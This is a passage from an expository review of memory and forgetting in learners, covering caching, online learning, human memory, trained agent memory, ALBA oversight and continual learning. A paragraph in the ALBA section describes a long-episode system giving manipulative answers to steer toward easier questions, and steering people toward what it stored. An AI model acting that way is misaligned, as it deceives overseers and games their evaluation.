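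James Crutchfield and Karl Young made this idea exact in 1989. They grouped histories into *causal states*, with two histories in the same state if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield later proved that the current causal state is the smallest summary that predicts all future observations as well as the full past does. Suppose a pump never trips on two consecutive days and otherwise trips with probability 1/2. However long the record is, the learner needs only one bit to predict future trips, which is whether the pump tripped today.

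To find the causal states, the learner needs the probability of each future given each past, and must choose which observations count as the future. The pump's causal state doesn't include whether it tripped on 3 March, because that has no effect on later trips. An insurer might still ask about it, but the learner would keep that information only if the future it was predicting included the insurer's question.

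The safe's code affects the future because it determines which digits will work. If the possible futures include the results of typing different numbers, histories with different codes belong to different causal states, so the learner has to keep the code. But a learner without room for the full causal state must rank its details, and the code ranks very low if the learner ranks them by predictive bits. Someone who types six random digits will almost certainly fail, so knowing the code removes only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the result. A one-bit forecast that settles whether it will rain tomorrow, when the odds are even, removes a whole bit. The learner would therefore drop the code and keep the forecast, because predictive bits don't measure how much depends on each prediction.

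*Graceful forgetting* (de Cheveigné, 2026) proposes that memory should "represent the past" rather than serve one particular task. It argues that plans are a poor format for storage because they cover few contingencies, may suit one goal at the expense of others, and are hard to update with new observations. Memory should instead hold statistics, such as counts and averages, and summarise them again whenever space runs out, so that older material becomes coarser.

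In a companion essay, *Graceful Forgetting II. Data as a Process* (2022), de Cheveigné recommends statistics that a learner can combine without the original data. If ten readings average 60°C and thirty others average 80°C, all forty average 75°C. The learner needs the counts as well as the averages to calculate this, and medians can't be combined this way.

Whether the safe's code can be recovered depends on which statistics are stored. Averaging the digits of 493027 in pairs gives 6.5, 1.5 and 4.5, which fit 240 different codes. The proposal also includes a dictionary for distinct events, which would suit the code better, and ten heuristics for choosing what to keep. The code scores well on novelty but badly on recurrence, which favours patterns that appear repeatedly. Links to goals or rewards would also count in its favour if the learner already had a reason to open the safe. So how the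 learner weighs the heuristics determines whether the code is kept. De Cheveigné acknowledges a tension between known and unknown needs, and concludes that the choices must ultimately reflect what worked in the past.

In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth suggests that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same concepts, which he calls natural abstractions, because little of the information in any part of the world reaches places far away. A water bottle contains a vast number of molecules, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Wentworth thinks shared concepts of this kind would explain how babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, which they could not do if they had to consider every possible way of classifying images. Natural abstractions would then supply the bias that Mitchell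 said a learner needs.

Wentworth's "telephone theorem" applies to worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. It states that information stays relevant over long distances only if the world conserves it almost perfectly along the way. A learner could try to keep only this information, but it would need to know what counts as far away. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, described a house that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction and its occupants' heart rates in another. Wentworth agreed that different directions can lead to different abstractions. A safe's lock conserves its code perfectly, but the code matters in only one place, so a learner that looked for information shared by large parts of the world would probably drop it. Wentworth also said that his mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge on the same abstractions.

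A learner could make sure it keeps the code by storing every random string it sees, but then it would also have to store ticket numbers, order numbers and serial numbers. A thousand six-digit strings take about 20,000 bits. If the learner had room for only fifty and no reason to prefer any, it would keep the code 5% of the time.

People usually do better because the manager told them what the number was for. Anyone who knows about safes can tell that these 20 bits matter more than an old ticket number. That knowledge isn't in the digits, so the learner must already have it or get it from someone. Knowing about safes also wouldn't lead anyone to keep a component's serial number that turns out, two years later, to identify a faulty batch.

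### Whether anyone can formalise relevance

Some cognitive scientists doubt that any formula could capture this kind of knowledge in general. Their argument draws on the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that uses logic to work out the effects of an action must also establish what the action leaves unchanged. Moving a cup doesn't alter the colour of the walls, but nobody can list every fact of this kind. Philosophers widened the problem by asking how a thinker can find the few facts that are relevant to its situation without first examining all the others. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that spends so long identifying irrelevant facts to ignore that a bomb goes off before it moves.

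John Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards argued in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012) that there can be no scientific theory of relevance itself. Relevant things have no other property in common, and what is relevant now may not be in a minute. They compared relevance with biological fitness. Fit organisms share no single feature either, but biologists can explain how natural selection produces them. They therefore looked for a process that keeps adjusting what an agent treats as relevant, for example by balancing efficiency against resilience.

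Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and three co-authors go further in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), arguing that an algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already defined the problem, while living things face a "large world" of ill-defined problems and must pick out what is relevant before there is anything to compute. A formal rule for this would depend on an earlier choice of what to represent, and a rule for that choice would depend on yet another choice. In their view, organisms can pick out what is relevant because having to keep themselves alive gives them goals of their own. If they are right, no fixed formula can tell a learner what to remember in every situation.

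The narrow frame problem has a partial solution. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to write one rule for each changeable fact, listing everything that can change it, so a program can assume the fact otherwise stays the same. This requires a complete list of causes, so it doesn't solve the wider problem. That problem is less severe for systems that don't reason from explicit lists. A language model can use its trained weights to pick out the relevant part of a text without first identifying everything irrelevant. It makes mistakes, as people do; the note-taker, for example, left out the overheating pump.

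A more basic objection starts from the thesis, which Ebtekar and colleagues discuss, that all physical processes are computable. If so, a program could in principle do whatever organisms do to find what is relevant. Jaeger and his co-authors reject this view of living things, but their argument depends on a philosophical account of what an organism is, which a defender of the thesis need not accept.

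The choice of what to store may not depend on whether organisms can find relevance in ways that no program can. An organism can recognise that a fact is relevant once a situation calls for it, but by then it may have forgotten the fact. Even with this ability, an organism that copied three of the eight fair bits would still be right 11 times in 16 on average, because nothing it had observed would indicate which bit someone would ask for.

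## Learning from past use what to keep

The learner could not tell from the eight fair bits which one it would be asked for, but it might be able to tell from a long run of questions. If it is repeatedly asked for bit 1, it can start keeping that bit. If this works in general, the learner needs no ranking of importance at the start, only a rule for learning one. How well the rule works depends on how closely later questions resemble earlier ones, and on whether the learner is given the missing item after it fails a question.

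### Caches

Computer scientists have studied this problem longest in caches. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of items from a larger, slower one. When a program requests an item that isn't in the cache (a miss), the computer fetches it from the slow memory and drops another item to make room. In 1966, László Belady of IBM described the best rule, which is to drop the item whose next request is furthest in the future. This rule gives the fewest possible misses but requires knowing every future request, so *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules* (Sleator and Tarjan, 1985) uses it as a standard for judging other rules.

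A common substitute is to drop the least recently used (LRU) item. Suppose a cache has room for three items, and a program requests A, B, C and D in a repeating cycle. The first three requests fill the cache, and the next six go as follows.

| Request | Cache afterwards with LRU | Result | Cache afterwards with Belady's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | B, C, D | miss | A, B, D | miss |
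| A | A, C, D | miss | A, B, D | hit |
| B | A, B, D | miss | A, B, D | hit |
| C | A, B, C | miss | A, C, D | miss |
| D | B, C, D | miss | A, C, D | hit |
| A | A, C, D | miss | A, C, D | hit |

Each request is for the item that LRU has just dropped. An adversary who knows any other deterministic rule can likewise work out which of the four items is missing and request it, so that rule also misses every time. Belady's rule misses at most once in three requests, because the program must request the other two items the rule kept before requesting the one it dropped.

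Sleator and Tarjan prove that, for a cache that holds *k* items, no deterministic rule without foresight can guarantee fewer than *k* times as many misses as Belady's rule. LRU achieves this limit, apart from a fixed number of extra misses at the start.

A factor of 100 for a cache of 100 items is a very weak guarantee, but it applies to caches of equal size. If LRU has room for *n* items and Belady's rule only *h*, the factor is *n*/(*n* − *h* + 1). When LRU has room for 200 items and Belady's rule 100, the factor is 200/101, or just under two, so doubling the memory makes up for most of LRU's lack of foresight even in the worst case.

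Sleator and Tarjan show that no such guarantee exists for a rule that drops the item with the fewest past requests. Suppose a program requests A and B 101 times each, then alternates between C and D for 200 requests. With three places, the rule keeps A and B because they have more past requests, so C and D keep replacing each other in the one remaining place and all 200 requests miss. Belady's rule misses only two of them. Counting past use did slightly better than LRU in the test by Mehrotra and colleagues, where most queries concerned a few of the labels, but it can be slow to adjust when demand changes.

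Random choices help against an adversary who must fix the requests in advance. Suppose there are four items and a cache that holds three. The learner can mark each item when the program requests it and, on a miss, drop a random unmarked item. If all three cached items are marked when a miss occurs, the learner first clears the marks and starts a new round.

1. The round starts with a miss. The learner drops one of three unmarked items at random.
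2. The next new request is for one of those three, so it misses with probability 1/3.
3. Two unmarked items remain, and either is equally likely to be missing, so the next new request misses with probability 1/2.
4. The last unmarked item is now certainly missing, and a request for it starts the next round.

The average is therefore 1 + 1/3 + 1/2, or about 1.83 misses per round, against one for Belady's rule. *A strongly competitive randomized paging algorithm* gives a method for a cache of any size. If the cache holds *k* items, the expected number of misses is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* times the minimum possible, plus a constant. For 100 items the factor is about 5.2, and no rule without foresight can guarantee a lower factor.

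A learner can also predict when each item will next be needed and apply Belady's rule to the predictions. If it always follows them, bad predictions can cause any number of unnecessary misses. Thodoris Lykouris and Sergei Vassilvitskii showed in 2018 how to combine machine-learned predictions with marking. Their method keeps the number of misses within a constant factor of that under Belady's rule if the predictions are accurate, and within a factor that grows only with the logarithm of *k* if they are not.

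Real programs rarely make adversarial requests. They tend to return to items they used recently, as LRU assumes they will, so LRU usually has only a small multiple of the fewest possible misses. Misses are also easy to fix because the system can fetch the missing item, whereas a note-taker can't fetch information they didn't record.

### Competing with a fixed set of policies

Bhattacharjee and Mahajan's learner is meant to make not many more mistakes than whichever of *N* policies for what to remember turns out best, which is less demanding than matching perfect foresight. The learner has these policies in addition to its own memory, and each policy has room for *M* facts. An adversary chooses the facts and questions, and a question that a policy can't answer counts as a mistake.

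Multiplicative weights is the usual method for following the best of several advisers, which here are storage policies. Every policy starts with the same weight and loses a fraction of it with each mistake. The learner stores a fact if the policies that would store it hold at least half the total weight. The learner needs room for at most 2*M* facts, because each policy can store only *M* facts and each stored fact needs half the total weight.

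Two problems arise when the advisers are memories. To identify which policies made a mistake, the learner has to track what each one holds, and simulating them all would take room for *MN* facts. The weights can also change faster than the learner can update its memory. Suppose one policy keeps 100 facts about geography and another keeps 100 about finance. While the first is ahead, the learner stores the geography facts. A few mistakes later the second takes the lead, and the learner needs 100 financial facts that it has already discarded. It can store them only when they appear again, so it may make 100 mistakes before it has them all, and by then the geography policy may be ahead again.

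Bhattacharjee and Mahajan solve this by changing the weights rarely. Each policy is either active or inactive, and the learner stores what at least half of the active policies would store. It deactivates policies that have made *M* or more mistakes, but only when they make up at least a third of the active ones. When none are left, it reactivates them all and resets their mistake counts. A learner with room for 2*M* facts makes at most about 6(OPT + *M*) log *N* mistakes, where OPT is the number of mistakes the best policy makes.

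This version assumes that the learner can look up what any policy holds. A second version doesn't need the lookup, but it needs room for 4*M* facts. It requires every question to be about a fact already taught, and it covers only policies that give each fact a fixed score and keep the highest-scoring ones. The learner can then estimate the lowest score that each policy still keeps, instead of storing a copy of the policy's memory. A policy that keeps the latest *M* facts doesn't qualify, because the score it gives a fact depends on when the fact arrived.

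The guarantee allows the learner many more mistakes than the best policy. With 1,000 policies and room for 100 facts in each, every 600 or so mistakes by the learner remove at least a third of the active policies. Sixteen such rounds remove them all, so the learner may make about 9,600 mistakes by the time the best policy has made 100. If the best policy fails on more than about 1% of questions, the learner could fail on every question without violating the bound. The learner may do much better in practice, but some loss is unavoidable. An adversary can split the policies into two halves that store different sets of 100 facts. A learner with room for 100 must lack at least 50 from one set, so the adversary asks about that set and then repeats the process within the half that answered perfectly. After ten rounds, the learner has made about 500 mistakes and one policy has made none.

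Recording past performance also takes memory. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, study an agent that follows one of *n* advisers each day for *T* days but can't store a record for each adviser. Ignoring smaller factors, an agent with room for *S* records can limit its total loss to √(*nT*/*S*) more than the best adviser's, if the daily losses don't depend on its choices. With 10,000 advisers, a million days and room for 100 records, the excess is about 10,000, or 1% of the number of days. Room for all 10,000 records would reduce it to 0.1%.

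Their agent repeatedly samples a few advisers and drops any whose record the others could together match if the agent followed the best of them in each period. If the world can respond to the agent's earlier choices, the agent needs room for roughly √*n* records to guarantee that its average excess loss will shrink towards zero. These advisers have no memories for the agent to copy, so a learner that chooses among memory policies needs this space and also faces the problem of lost facts.

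Bhattacharjee and Mahajan's result does address the problem of wrong odds, because a learner that starts with no idea whether people will ask about geography or finance can find out and adapt. But in their model, a learner that fails a question is then shown the answer, which it can store for next time. A manager who asks about overheating pumps doesn't tell the note-taker what the engineer said. Their result also compares the learner only with a list of policies that somebody drew up beforehand. If every policy on the list gives casual remarks about temperature a low score, even the best one loses the engineer's remark, and the learner can match that policy's performance without keeping any such remarks.

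### Human memory

In 1991 the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler examined how often words recurred in *New York Times* headlines and in speech to young children, and how often the same people emailed Anderson. In all three, a word or sender was less likely to appear on a given day the longer it had been absent, and more likely the more often it had appeared before. As the absence lengthened, the chance fell quickly at first and then ever more slowly, much as people's recall does in the laboratory. Anderson and Schooler concluded that human memory makes items available according to how likely they are to be needed.

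Suppose, for example, that the odds of needing an item are 1 to 10 after a day without use and fall in inverse proportion to the time since it was last used, to 1 to 100 after ten days and 1 to 1,000 after a hundred. One more day greatly reduces the odds for an item last used yesterday but barely changes them for one last used a hundred days ago. A well-designed memory would therefore lose recently used items quickly and older ones slowly.

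The match is evidence that past use is, on average, a good guide to later need. It doesn't show that the brain calculates these odds, since evolution or a simpler mechanism could produce the same curve. The odds also reflect only how likely an item is to recur, not how much would depend on it, so a memory tuned to them would drop important items that are rarely used, such as the code for a safe.

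People may also be able to raise the value of a memory after it forms. In 2015, Joseph Dunsmoor and colleagues had participants sort pictures of animals and tools, then showed them new pictures from both categories, often giving a mild electric shock with pictures from one category. In a surprise test a day later, participants recognised more of the earlier pictures from the shocked category than from the other, even though those earlier pictures had come without shocks. The difference also appeared after six hours but not in an immediate test, which suggests that the shocks affected how the brain stabilised the older memories rather than how well people had first taken them in.

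Later results are mixed. Some of the same researchers reported a similar effect in 2017 with rewards instead of shocks. In 2022 Felix Kalbe and Lars Schwabe published a series of experiments with shocks and found no convincing evidence that the shocks improved memory for the earlier pictures. In 2025 Robert Reinhart's group at Boston University reported ten studies with about 650 participants, in which a striking event strengthened weak memories from before it, and did so more when those memories resembled the event. If the effect depends on resemblance, differences in materials might explain some of the disagreement, but the effect isn't yet well enough established to rely on heavily.

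Even if this effect is real, it has two limits as an answer to the problem of deletion. The later event can strengthen an earlier memory only while some trace of that memory survives. And in Dunsmoor's design, the event strengthened memories from a category that participants already had, so a shock that follows pictures of tools can strengthen memory for other tools seen earlier. It is much less clear whether a later event could help preserve a detail whose connection to it nobody recognises until months afterwards.

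### Agents trained to decide what to store

Developers of AI agents have begun to train them to judge what to keep. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a move from handwritten memory rules towards rules that models acquire through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to repeat choices that earned higher rewards.

In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to manage notes about long conversations. For each new piece of information, the model adds a note, updates one, deletes one or does nothing. A second model then uses the notes to answer a question, and a correct answer earns a reward. In one example, a user mentions adopting a dog named Buddy and later mentions another named Scout. An untrained system treated this as a contradiction and replaced Buddy with Scout, while the trained one recorded both dogs.

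Training used only 152 questions from LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations. The table shows the scores out of 100 that a separate language model gave to answers on other LoCoMo questions. Mem0 is an existing memory system that relies on written instructions. The imitation method trained the same models to copy examples from GPT-5, a much larger model, without rewarding them for later answers.

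| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 45.7 | 53.3 |
| Imitation of GPT-5 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Best reinforcement method | 62.7 | 61.5 |

Reinforcement learning clearly beat the written instructions, but imitation alone produced about three-quarters of the gain with Llama and nearly all of it with Qwen. Much of the improvement could therefore be achieved by copying how a stronger model already chooses and uses its notes. Yan and colleagues also trained the answering model, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from better choices about what to store.

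A model trained by reward learns what to keep only for the kinds of question that earn a reward. If one question in 10,000 concerns a component's serial number, a set of 152 training questions has about a 1.5% chance of including at least one. Without such a question, training would not reward the model for keeping serial numbers, and if space were short, it would favor dropping them.

Rewards also arrive late, the difficulty Sun and colleagues acknowledged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a method of passing rewards back to earlier steps, in which a setting called λ controls how quickly the credit fades. If λ is 0.95 and nothing else reduces the credit, a choice 100 steps before the reward receives 0.6% of it. Raising λ to 0.99 increases this to 37%, but the many irrelevant choices in between then also receive large shares, which makes the signal noisier. Working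 out which earlier choices deserve credit for a result is called credit assignment, and the survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes it as a fundamental obstacle for trained memory.

Some methods avoid the delay by rewarding only what happens soon. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) trains a controller to decide when an agent should tidy its memory, with a reward based on how well and how efficiently the agent completes the task. The paper acknowledges that tidying may also help a later task, a benefit this reward does not count.

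Training a model to manage memory makes it harder to credit the right choices, a problem that *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix. A popular training method, GRPO, has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the choices in the attempts that scored above average. Suppose the model works through the same twenty conversations with a user in two attempts. In the first conversation, it records the user's allergy in one attempt but not in the other. In the tenth, it makes the same good choices in both. If the final question is about the allergy, only one attempt succeeds, so the training rewards that attempt's choices in the tenth conversation and penalises the identical choices in the other.

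*Memory-R2* adds a local comparison. The training program restores the memory from before the tenth conversation, has the model redo only that conversation several times, and compares the results. All the attempts start from the same notes, so any difference comes from what the model did in that conversation. The program also still compares results at the end, because a later update can overwrite a useful note. Training starts with at most 8 conversations in a sequence and moves on to 16 and then 32, so that the model learns basic skills before early errors can affect many later conversations.

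The local comparison also gives feedback sooner, because it tests new notes immediately on the questions whose evidence lies in the conversation they record. This requires training data that already contain the questions and show where the evidence for each one is. An agent at work has neither the questions nor the location of their evidence. The method can therefore improve a model's skill at storing what questions of a known kind require, but only if somebody has supplied the questions.

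Other solutions also rely on knowledge of what will be needed. *MemPO* (2026) gives separate credit for retaining information relevant to the task, but its agent has the question from the start. *DeltaMem* (2026) rewards the memory itself by comparing it with generated examples of what it should become. The model gets immediate feedback and learns the standard of importance in those examples.

An agent also learns more from use about the notes it kept than about the ones it deleted. If it consults a note and succeeds, it can credit the note, but if it fails because it deleted a note, it may not be able to tell which deletion was responsible, or that any deletion was. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes asking whether the agent would have succeeded without a given memory. Testing whether a discarded item would have helped requires a copy of the item, so trainers who hold the full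 conversations can run that test, but an agent that has deleted its history can't.

### Overseers who must judge what to store

A person could instead score each storage decision when the learner makes it, so the learner wouldn't have to wait for a later question. *ALBA requires incremental design of good long term memory systems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines what this would require of the person. ALBA is Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems that do what their operators want. The operators first train a weak system by scoring its performance in short episodes, then use its help to oversee a stronger one, and so on.

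Some actions in an episode store information for later episodes, so the operators have to score how useful that information will be. According to the post, physical observations such as photographs pose little difficulty, since a system can usually store them all. The results of computations are harder to handle because storing the answer to every possible calculation would mean running them all, so the operators need some idea of which ones will be worth having.

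Which information is worth keeping may also depend on who will use it. Two students preparing for the same test read different things and take different notes, and one student's notes may be of little use to the other. A book serves many readers but is less efficient for each than personal notes would be. Operators who don't know how a later system will process information could store whatever any of the candidate designs would need, but the amount to store would grow with the number of designs.

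According to the post, the general problem is at least as hard as having a good prior, meaning good starting probabilities for facts about the world and the results of calculations. The operators would have to guess, before getting much feedback, what they will later want to compute. Unforeseen questions posed the same problem for the expected-value reply, except that here a person has to supply the assumption.

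Some networks have learned how to update another network's parameters, and a system might similarly learn from experience what to store. According to the post, this "learning to learn" only moves the point at which somebody has to judge what to keep. If the trainers group ten episodes into one long episode and reward the system for its performance over all ten, it can learn to carry information from the first to the tenth, but somebody still has to judge what it should carry into the eleventh. Such judgments are needed at fewer points, which helps, but by the post's estimate the total work of oversight goes up.

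Longer episodes also create an incentive to manipulate. If one answer can influence which question comes next, a system rewarded over the whole episode may give manipulative answers that lead to easier questions. An agent that chooses what to remember could likewise steer people towards what it has stored, which would make its choices look good. The post suggests fixing the questions in advance or changing the training objective.

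The post's optimism depends on bootstrapping. At the start, the operators need to judge only what a weak system should store. That system then helps them decide what a stronger one should store, so they never need to solve the whole problem at once. But this requires each system to be good enough at judging the needs of the next, and the post calls the memory problem one of the "most magic" parts of ALBA. Bootstrapping also can't recover information that an earlier stage discarded, unless it can be recalculated from inputs that were kept.

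In the only reply to the post, a commenter rejects its standard, arguing that ALBA doesn't need the best possible memory, only one that competes with a benchmark AI's. ALBA can use that AI's mechanism for deciding what to store, so operators wouldn't have to predict future computations or know how later systems will think. On this view, remaining open to correction would take little memory, and perhaps none. This is a good answer if the aim is to keep up with a rival system, which resembles Bhattacharjee and Mahajan's aim of matching the best policy on a list. In both cases, the learner has the same omissions as whatever it is compared with.

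Jessica Taylor raised a broader doubt about ALBA in the 2017 post *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*. She argued that the scheme could reproduce only abilities that come from learning with feedback. Object recognition can be learned this way, but philosophy can't, because philosophers get no reliable feedback on which answers were right. Christiano mostly accepted her description of his position, but replied that learning was the dominant part of powerful AI and the more urgent part to make safe. Deciding what to remember can be learned from feedback only in part. Frequent questions provide plenty of feedback about what to keep, but the feedback from a question that comes only once arrives after the decision has been made.

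## Keeping and losing knowledge in networks that go on learning

A neural network's abilities share the same weights, so they can't be kept or discarded one at a time, as an agent's written notes can. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current examples, without taking old examples into account. Training on a new task therefore changes weights that an old task also depends on, which causes catastrophic forgetting.

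Researchers have tried to prevent this by protecting the weights that old tasks relied on, and by training the network on old examples again.

### An importance score for every weight

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced *elastic weight consolidation*, which is a fixed criterion in a very pure form. After the network has learned task A, the method scores how important each weight is to that task. It then trains the network on task B by minimising

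L(*θ*) = L_B(*θ*) + Σᵢ (*λ*/2) *F*ᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ\*)².

Here L_B is the error on task B, *θ*ᵢ\* is the value of weight *i* after task A, and *λ* sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The second term acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with *F*ᵢ as the stiffness.

The stiffness comes from the *Fisher information*:

*F*ᵢ = E[(∂ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*) / ∂*θ*ᵢ)²].

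According to *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), this measures how sensitive the model's likelihood is to a small change in the weight. The likelihood is the probability the model gives to the observed answers. Researchers usually estimate this sensitivity from a sample of old examples. For the image tasks in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 examples were enough.

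The justification is the same as for keeping a belief state. A learner that kept its exact beliefs about the weights after task A would no longer need that task's data. A large network can't compute those beliefs exactly, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate them with a bell curve around the old weights, narrow for weights with a high score and wide for the others.

Suppose a network with two weights predicts the flow through a pipe in litres per second, adding *w*_A if pump A is running and *w*_B if pump B is running. At the old site, pump A runs alone for 999 hours in every 1,000, and a standby pump, B, runs alone for the other hour. Each delivers 10 litres per second, so the network learns 10 for both weights. If the measurement noise has a variance of 1, each weight's Fisher score is the share of hours in which its pump runs, which is 0.999 for A and 0.001 for B.

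At a new site, the two pumps run together through a narrow pipe that carries only 12 litres per second. The network's two weights can't fit all three facts. In the table, *λ* = 1 and the loss is half the squared error.

| Training at the new site | *w*_A (correct at old site: 10) | *w*_B (correct at old site: 10) | Both pumps (correct at new site: 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 10 | 20 |
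| No penalty | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Same stiffness (1) for both weights | 7.33 | 7.33 | 14.67 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 9.99 | 2.02 | 12.01 |

Elastic weight consolidation preserves the prediction for pump A and learns the new site almost perfectly, but its prediction for pump B becomes wrong. If pump A then breaks down at the old site, the network predicts that pump B, the standby pump, will deliver 2 litres per second instead of 10. The score was accurate about the old task, in which pump B hardly ever ran. But pump B matters most when pump A breaks down, and the score is an average over ordinary hours, so breakdowns barely affect it. A score calculated from a sample of 200 hours would be even worse, because there is an 82% chance that pump B runs in none of them and gets a score of exactly zero. Someone who knows what a standby pump is for could raise the score by hand.

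Elastic weight consolidation did well in the original experiments. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Ordinary training ruined performance on earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task better but kept the network from learning the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, errors grew only modestly as tasks were added. The researchers also trained networks on ten Atari games, with a maximum total score of 10 for playing all of them at human level or better. The total stayed below 1 without the method. A network that used it learned several games, but training a separate network for each game worked better.

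They then checked the scores by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned one game. Noise restricted to changes that the scores marked as irrelevant should have done no harm, but it did as much harm as noise scaled according to the scores. The researchers concluded that they had been "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant". The scores can therefore be wrong even about the task on which they were measured.

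### Keeping a random sample of old examples

*Replay* mixes stored examples from old tasks into the training on new ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store would have to grow with them. A store of fixed size needs a rule for what to drop, and a common one is reservoir sampling, which Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use in their experiments. With room for *B* examples, it works as follows:

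1. Store the first *B* examples.
2. When example number *T* arrives, store it with probability *B*/*T*.
3. If it goes in, drop a stored example at random to make room.

After *T* examples, each has the same chance, *B*/*T*, of being in a store that holds *B*. To see why, suppose this holds after *T* − 1 examples, so that each is in the store with probability *B*/(*T* − 1). The next example replaces any particular stored one with probability *B*/*T* × 1/*B* = 1/*T*. An old example is therefore still in the store with probability *B*/(*T* − 1) × (*T* − 1)/*T*, which is *B*/*T*. The method doesn't require knowing the length of the stream in advance.

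The rule selects examples without regard to their importance. It suits questions about what is common. Stored examples can also be used to test a hypothesis that nobody had when the examples arrived, which a table of Fisher scores can't. But a store of 1,000 hours from the old site would contain an average of one hour of pump B, with a 37% chance of containing none. An event that happened once in a million examples has a 0.1% chance of being in the store.

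Someone also has to decide what counts as one example. If a learner samples 1,000 single tosses from a million tosses of a coin, the sample will contain only about one pair of neighbouring tosses, so it is nearly useless for finding out whether the coin tends to repeat its last result. A sample of 500 neighbouring pairs takes the same space and would settle the question easily.

### When forgetting is the right choice

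Kumar and colleagues judge a continually learning agent by its average reward over an endless future, with a limit on how much it can compute at each step. They reject the usual test, which is how well a network still performs on its old tasks. By their measure, an agent loses nothing by forgetting a task that never returns, and little by forgetting one it can quickly relearn. They compare this relearning to a person working out how to fill in the same tax forms again every year.

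For prediction tasks, they separate the damage from limited memory into two parts. *Forgetting* is the loss of useful information that the agent had stored. *Implasticity* is the failure to take in useful information from a new observation. Suppose *U*ₛ is the agent's retained state after observation *O*ₛ, and I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z. If the statistics of the process are stable and each new input is independent of the past, the long-run error is

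I(future; *U*ₛ₋₁ | *U*ₛ, *O*ₛ) + I(future; *O*ₛ | *U*ₛ),

where the first term is forgetting and the second is implasticity. For example, an agent with room for one bit holds a random bit *A* when another, *B*, arrives, and it will later have to predict both. If it keeps *A*, forgetting is 0 and implasticity is 1 bit. If it replaces *A* with *B*, the figures are reversed. It can move the loss from one term to the other, but with one bit of memory it can't get rid of it.

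Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Kumar and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that tracks a drifting quantity by moving a single estimate a fraction of the way towards each new reading. A reading from ten steps ago still makes up 3.5% of the estimate if that fraction is 10%, but only 0.05% if it is 50%. The best fraction is smaller when the quantity drifts more slowly, and they prove that it doesn't depend on the agent's memory capacity. The agent can adjust the fraction from experience, although they admit that their analysis leaves out the memory this needs.

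An agent with too little memory never finishes learning, even in a world that doesn't change. In another of their examples, a bit flips at each step with a fixed but unknown probability. An agent with ample memory learns that probability, but one with a single bit of memory does best to store the latest value and rely on its initial guess about how often flips occur. If that guess is 30% and the true probability is 90%, it will predict "no flip" and be wrong nine times out of ten, however long it runs.

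The case studies use shuffled digits again, now with the labels shuffled too, so that one task gives little help with another. Every second task is the same one, and each of the others appears once. Kumar and colleagues compared three agents, which replayed stored examples as they learned:

- An agent with room for a million examples remembered the one-off tasks. An agent with room for 1,000 forgot them, but its average accuracy was about the same.
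- A third agent periodically erased its network and its store. It did clearly worse than one that never did so when each task lasted 2,000 steps, but only slightly worse when tasks lasted 20,000 steps and left plenty of time to relearn.
- When the researchers shrank the network's hidden layers from 1,000 units towards 10, the agent that erased everything came out ahead.

These results are good evidence that forgetting is not always a failure, but weaker evidence that an agent can tell what to forget, because the researchers wrote the schedule and knew that the one-off tasks would never return. The formulas have a similar limit because their probabilities are the designer's assessment of what will happen. As with expected value, they assign no value to information that would answer a question the designer did not foresee.

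### A world bigger than the learner

This approach assumes the *big world hypothesis*. As Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) summarises it, the world is often several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which can't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Such an agent should keep adjusting an approximate solution to suit its current circumstances. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) concludes that designers must make the agent take in, keep and discard the right information, and criticises existing test environments for changing in unnatural ways.

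The hypothesis is also relevant to elastic weight consolidation. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected the method to work because a large network usually has many settings that solve a task equally well, so at least one setting that solves task B is probably close to the solution for task A. A network that is small for its world, as in the example with two pumps, may have no such setting.

Javed's version is a claim about many problems, so it could be false of any particular one. Lewandowski and colleagues try to define the agent so that the claim is always true. They object to the capacity limit that Kumar and colleagues impose from outside, because it is hard to measure or enforce except in simple cases. They instead treat the agent as a computation that runs inside its environment, like a machine built from cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules.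 However large such a machine becomes, it occupies a finite part of an unlimited grid. But the agent's history may still fit within its capacity, so neither version establishes how much a given learner must lose.

### Learning for a future that differs from the past

A learner with too little storage could try to predict how its tasks will change. The Future Learning Collective, a group of researchers on natural and artificial intelligence, calls this prospective learning. *Prospective Learning* (2022) proposes that a learner should remember the parts of its past that it believes will be useful later. One example is the western scrub-jay, which stops hiding food where it spoils or other birds steal it. The group acknowledges that a learner with unlimited computing power could handle part of the problem by storing everything and retraining from scratch.

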